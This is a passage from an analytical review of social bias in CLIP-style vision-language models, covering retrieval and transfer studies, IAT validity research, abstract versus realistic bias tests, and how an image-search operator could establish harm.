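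Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm is serious in its own right, not only when it leads to lost jobs or loans, because stereotypes help to justify treating groups unequally. On this view, a demeaning search result can wrong people even if they lose nothing else by it. But this kind of harm requires a portrayal, and a cosine similarity in a file is not a portrayal of anyone until a program uses it to label, rank or describe people.

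### Harm without agreement

The preference for flowers over insects raises the agreement rate and harms no one. A harmful association can also lower the rate. People's IAT results favour the young on average, but *From Global to Local* cites evidence that CLIP associates images of young people with crime. That association would count as disagreement in a valence test, yet labelling teenagers as criminals in a photo library would demean them.

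Pleasant associations can also accompany unequal treatment. In another finding that the paper cites, CLIP matched photos of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". A smile is pleasant, so such a match could improve women's valence score even though it gets their profession wrong. In the experiment with edited workplace photos, the models associated women with being more approachable but men with being better paid.

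In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Asian women had the most pleasant associations of the six groups. But a test of valence can't detect the kind of exclusion Wolfe and Caliskan found, in which BLIP hardly ever identified Asian people as American.

### From associations to search results

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* also provides the main evidence that associations carry over into a task. Ghate and colleagues tested two CLIP models and BLIP-2, without further training, on retrieval, in which a program finds the texts nearest to an image or the images nearest to a text.

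One experiment used 1,000 face images for each of six groups defined by race and gender. To get enough images, the team blended pairs of photos of people from the same group, all with neutral expressions. The program gave each face a valence score with the single-category test, using 50 very pleasant or very unpleasant words. It then retrieved the 500 sentences nearest to the face from a list of about 20,000, each built around a word that people had rated, and averaged the ratings of those words. Within each group, it calculated the rank correlation between the faces' valence scores and their average ratings.

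The other experiments varied what the program scored and what it retrieved. The table gives the average correlation for each.

| Score | What the program retrieved | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of a face | Rated words | 0.81 |
| Valence of a group phrase, such as "Black woman" | Rated pictures | 0.78 |
| Closeness of a rated picture to a group | Group phrases | 0.91 |
| Closeness of a rated word to a group | Faces | 0.78 |
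| Baseline: valence of a picture | Rated words | 0.84 |
| Baseline: valence of a word | Rated pictures | 0.87 |
| Baseline: closeness of a face to a group | Group phrases | 0.94 |
| Baseline: closeness of a group phrase to a group | Faces | 0.76 |

With three models and up to six groups per experiment, there are 114 analyses, and their average correlation is 0.83. Of these, 42 are baselines that test accuracy rather than social bias, such as whether a pleasant picture retrieves pleasant words. Without them, the average is still about 0.82.

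The team calculated the correlation of 0.83 within each group, so it doesn't show how the models treat one group compared with another. It would be just as high if the models retrieved equally pleasant words, on average, for all six groups, provided that the faces within each group differed. The groups' standardised valence scores, lowest for Black women and highest for Asian women, don't show how large a difference a user would notice. Comparing the average rating of the words retrieved for Black women's faces with the average for Asian women's would measure unequal treatment more directly.

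The team also measured how close each group was to emotionally charged words and pictures, both pleasant and unpleasant. White men and White women scored highest (0.48 and 0.46), while Black women scored −0.58. This result is more troubling for Black women because their photos might appear less often in searches for either pleasant or unpleasant things. An EAT would largely miss this because the pleasant and unpleasant associations cancel out.

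### How much of the correlation is built in?

Both measures in the retrieval study come from the same cosines. Suppose a face has cosines of 0.26 with "happy", 0.25 with "gentle", 0.22 with "cruel" and 0.21 with "nightmare". Its average cosine is 0.04 higher for the pleasant words than for the unpleasant ones, so its valence score is positive. A program that retrieves the two nearest words returns "happy" and "gentle". For a face with the opposite pattern, the score is negative and the program returns "nightmare" and "cruel". In an example this small, the retrieved words are almost bound to match the sign of the score.

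The two measures could differ more in the real experiment, because the valence score uses 50 extreme words, whereas the program retrieves 500 from a list of 20,000. If the words nearest to a face were mostly neutral ones about hair or age, the extreme words would predict little. The high correlation therefore suggests that valence affects similarities consistently across a large vocabulary. But both measures summarize the same set of similarities, so the correlation doesn't show whether those similarities predict anything independent, such as which portrait a customer chose.

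Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship is "not trivial" because it differs between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures using phrases about a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. They suggest that the correlations are lower for these men because the training data mention them less often.

The variation shows that arithmetic alone doesn't determine the correlation. However, it could have a purely statistical cause. If the phrases for Asian men varied less in valence than the phrases for White women, their correlation would be lower even if the model treated both groups the same way. The pattern also changes between experiments. In the same model, the correlation was only 0.53 for White women and 0.86 for Black women when group phrases were used to retrieve faces. Ghate and colleagues attribute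 this to people writing "woman" when they mean a White woman, which leaves the model with a weak representation of "White woman". That may be right, but then a high correlation for a group in one task doesn't reliably predict its correlation in another.

The paper also reports stronger carry-over in larger models. For White women's faces, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger. The correlation rose nearly as much in a baseline with no social groups (from 0.80 to 0.88), so the larger model may simply match words and pictures more consistently. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

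For image search, the overlap between the two measures is a reason for concern as well as a limitation, because a basic search program does not correct unwanted associations in the embedding before it returns results.

### What happens when a language model uses the embeddings?

*From Global to Local* studied a less direct use of CLIP models: supplying visual information to a language model. From the 29 models that Cherti and colleagues trained, the team chose ten with similar accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the language model Phi-3 through a small two-layer network. They trained only this network, using the same captions and questions about images for all ten models.

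The team measured bias in each CLIP model beforehand in two ways. The first was the gap between groups in how often the model ranked an image's correct caption among its top five results. The second, MaxSkew, measures how far each group's share of the top 1,000 faces for a description such as "a smart person" departs from its share of all the faces. For example, if men make up half of all the faces but 75% of the top results, their skew is ln(0.75/0.5), or about 0.41. After training, the team compared how well the combined models answered questions and wrote captions for images of different groups, and how much the answers and captions reflected the gender or skin tone of the people shown.

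This gave 28 correlations between bias before and after training, and none was significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between bias by ethnicity in CLIP and bias by skin tone in the combined model. The direction of the bias didn't reliably carry over either. A CLIP model that worked better for people with lighter skin didn't reliably produce a combined model that also worked better for them.

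Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a study of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.5 roughly 70% of the time. The 95% interval around the strongest result runs from about zero to 0.90. Using all 29 models would have given about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but those models differ more in accuracy, which could itself have affected the results.

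*From Global to Local* offers an explanation for the lack of a link. The language model, Phi-3, is frozen, so each connecting network has to translate its CLIP model's embeddings into the form Phi-3 already uses. With enough training, the ten translations become nearly the same, and so do their biases. The remaining differences would then be random.

To test this, the team listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of images in each model, then compared the models' lists, also by cosine. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine is high whenever all the numbers in both lists are positive and of similar size. For example, the lists (0.90, 0.92, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.92, 0.90) have a cosine of 0.999, although the image pairs rank in opposite orders. Training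 could have raised the figure just by bunching all the embeddings together. An ordinary correlation between the lists would avoid this problem. Training the same CLIP model several times with different random starting points would also help. If bias varied as much between those runs as between different CLIP models, the explanation would be much more convincing.

According to the paper, Wang and Russakovsky found that bias in a vision model could survive further training only when the new data were scarce or biased themselves. A developer who adapts a CLIP-style model with a few thousand examples therefore can't count on the training to remove the original associations.

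### Bias also varies between kinds of image

Before any further training, *From Global to Local* grouped the images of one photo collection by their embeddings, which produced five recognisable groups, including sports scenes and pictures with guitars. It then ranked the 29 CLIP models by how much their success at finding the correct captions varied between different people. The table shows how closely the ranking on each group of images matched the ranking on the whole collection.

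| Images | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked photos | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | – |

Only the correlations for watermarked photos were significant. The model with the fourth lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars, so a developer who chose it for a music website because of its overall score would have picked the worst model by this measure.

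Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. The team required only 100 images per group, and in a group of that size split evenly between women and men, each success rate could have a standard error of about seven percentage points. Repeating the comparison with several thousand images per group would show how much of the inconsistency remains.

### Why both studies can be right

The retrieval study and the transfer study examined different uses. Image search relies directly on a model's similarities, whereas the language model receives a translated version that further training has changed. An association that matters in image search could easily fade in the language model.

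Another difference is that the retrieval study compared faces within a model, while the transfer study compared models with each other. If all ten combined models described women in equally stereotyped ways, the transfer study would find no correlation, because the models wouldn't differ in bias. Its result therefore means that bias in a CLIP model doesn't help predict which combined model will be more biased, not that the combined models are fair.

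The transfer study didn't measure valence either. It measured caption retrieval and skewed search results, and none of the 26 association tests corresponds directly to either. It is therefore still untested whether an unpleasant association with a group remains after this kind of training.

### Does the IAT predict how people behave?

Psychologists similarly ask whether people's IAT scores predict how they treat others. The answer matters here because the agreement rate uses the IAT as its measure of human associations. If IAT scores are only weakly related to discrimination, a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that the model will discriminate.

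Estimates of the link between Implicit Association Test scores and behaviour have fallen over time. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) combined 122 reports and found that scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses. For tests about Black and White people the average was 0.236, but Oswald and colleagues put it at 0.148 in 2013. According to *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015), most of the difference comes from which results each team included. Oswald's team counted many results that the original researchers had no reason to expect, including 33 correlations with behaviour towards White people, which averaged −0.02. Under the 2009 paper's rules for including results, the Oswald team's average would have been 0.204.

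Fuller (2021), in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, considers both policies defensible. Leaving out unexpected results keeps barely related pairs of measures from diluting the average, while including them avoids relying on predictions that may have been inconsistent across studies.

The largest of these analyses is *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), with 217 reports and 36,071 participants. The standard IAT had an average correlation of about 0.10 with behaviour towards social groups. Results varied so much that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. The average was 0.37 in 13 studies with several favourable features, including a close match between the test and the behaviour, and 0.02 in six studies without them. The team identified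 these features in the same data, so 0.37 may be an overestimate. Half of the studies had 40 participants or fewer, which is too few to detect a correlation of 0.10 reliably.

More recently, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* correlated four indirect tests with 250 outcomes. The IAT's correlations averaged 0.079 overall and only 0.04 for age.

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in behaviour. Suppose half of a group of managers discriminate. If the correlation between discriminating and scoring above the median on a race IAT were 0.10, 55% of the high scorers would discriminate, compared with 45% of the low scorers. The test would be useless for deciding which managers to dismiss. But Greenwald and his co-authors argue that effects of this size can matter to society when they influence many people at once or the same person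 repeatedly. Fuller broadly agrees and points out that ibuprofen's correlation with headache relief is about 0.14.

Critics remain unconvinced. In their rejoinder, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues maintain that all the analyses show that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no support for the claim that the test adds anything of practical value to asking people directly. Two sets of results suggest, against Schimmack, that the test does add something. Kurdi and colleagues found that implicit measures had a small link with behaviour (0.14 in standardised units) after accounting for explicit ones. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports a similar figure (0.12) for tests about race and hair. Whether links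 of this size are of practical value depends on the decision being made. As Fuller also notes, they don't establish that implicit bias causes the behaviour.

The human figures can't be used as estimates for models. People can notice an association and decide not to act on it, and they also respond to rules and to other people. A search program that ranks photos by cosine does none of this, so its associations should affect its results much more directly. The finding about matching may apply better to models. A test that uses the same kinds of image and text as a real task should predict that task's results better than a general test of valence does.

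### Abstract tests and realistic ones

Research on language models gives a further reason not to rely on abstract tests. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared short artificial tests of gender and occupation with three tasks closer to real use. A model wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The team applied the same three measures to both kinds of test:

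- Neutrality is the average gap between the shares of men and women for each occupation, ignoring direction.
- Skew is the same average with the direction kept, so that leaning towards men in one occupation can cancel leaning towards women in another.
- Stereotype measures how much more often the text follows the usual stereotype than goes against it.

Suppose a model writes stories about nurses and mechanics. The three measures can give quite different results:

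| Stories | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses are women and all mechanics are men | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone is a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of each occupation are women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stereotype score in the second row is perfect even though the stories include no women, so a test for one form of representational harm can miss another entirely.

Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between the artificial tests and the realistic tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in Language Models* (2024), gives an example with three sizes of the language model Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests. In the nine comparisons on realistic tasks (three measures for each of three tasks), it was the least biased only twice, when about three times would be expected by chance. Results on the realistic tasks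 didn't agree well with each other either.

The earlier version covered only seven models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. It also covered only one kind of bias, and the researchers wrote the "realistic" prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. The models were text models, so the result applies to CLIP-style models only by analogy. Still, the result means that anyone who uses an artificial test as a substitute for a real task should first check that the two are related.

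Similar problems arise in models that accept images and generate text. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* that many existing bias tests no longer work because the models refuse to answer. On four older tests with questions about a pictured person's job or character, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%.

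The team therefore gave the models ordinary tasks and attached a face as the user's own photo. The models had to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term and answer exam questions. Refusals fell to zero. All 20 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, varied their output with the user's apparent gender and race. For example, the stories featured more mechanics for men and more nurses for women.

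The table gives gender scores for five of the models. A score of 0 means no difference between female and male users, and 100 is the maximum.

| Model | Stories | Explanations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The scores can't be negative, so random variation pushes them above zero even in a fair model, and small differences between them mean little. The larger differences show how much a model's score depends on the task. InternVL3.5-14B had the highest score for stories but one of the lowest for explanations. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation calculated from the published story and explanation scores is about −0.40. It isn't statistically significant, but it provides no evidence that a model with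 less biased stories will also have less biased explanations.

### What would establish harm in a deployed system?

Evidence of harm has to come from the system that people use. For example, a stock-photo agency might use a CLIP-style model for search and pay people whenever a customer buys their portrait. The agency could take phrases that customers type, such as "friendly doctor", and compare each group's share of the first page of results with its share of the suitable portraits. To check whether smiles or lighting explain a gap, it could repeat the searches with edited versions of the same photos.

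A gap on the first page would not prove that anyone lost money, because customers might scroll further. The agency could test this by randomly assigning half of its customers to the current ranking and half to one that corrects the gap. Suppose each half bought 10,000 portraits, and portraits of Black women made up 4% of sales with the current ranking and 5% with the corrected one. This difference would be good evidence of allocative harm, because its 95% interval would be roughly 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points if the purchases were independent.

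To show that the model's associations caused the harm, the agency would have to change only those associations. It could add a third version of the search engine, with the valence difference between groups removed from the embeddings and everything else unchanged. If sales of Black women's portraits didn't recover, something else would probably have caused the drop, such as how photographers had labelled the pictures.

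Representational harm can occur without anyone losing a sale, so showing it requires different evidence. The agency could record how often ordinary searches return demeaning results and ask people from the groups concerned how they interpret those results. Blodgett and colleagues recommend engaging in this way with the people a system affects. Researchers could also test whether the results change what customers believe, as Guilbeault and colleagues did with Google's images of occupations.

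One round of testing wouldn't be enough, because the agency will add photos and may replace the model, and customers will search for new things. Hirota and colleagues recommend measuring bias throughout a system's deployment. They suggest that continuous monitoring and improvement may be one reason the commercial models in their study were less biased than the open ones.
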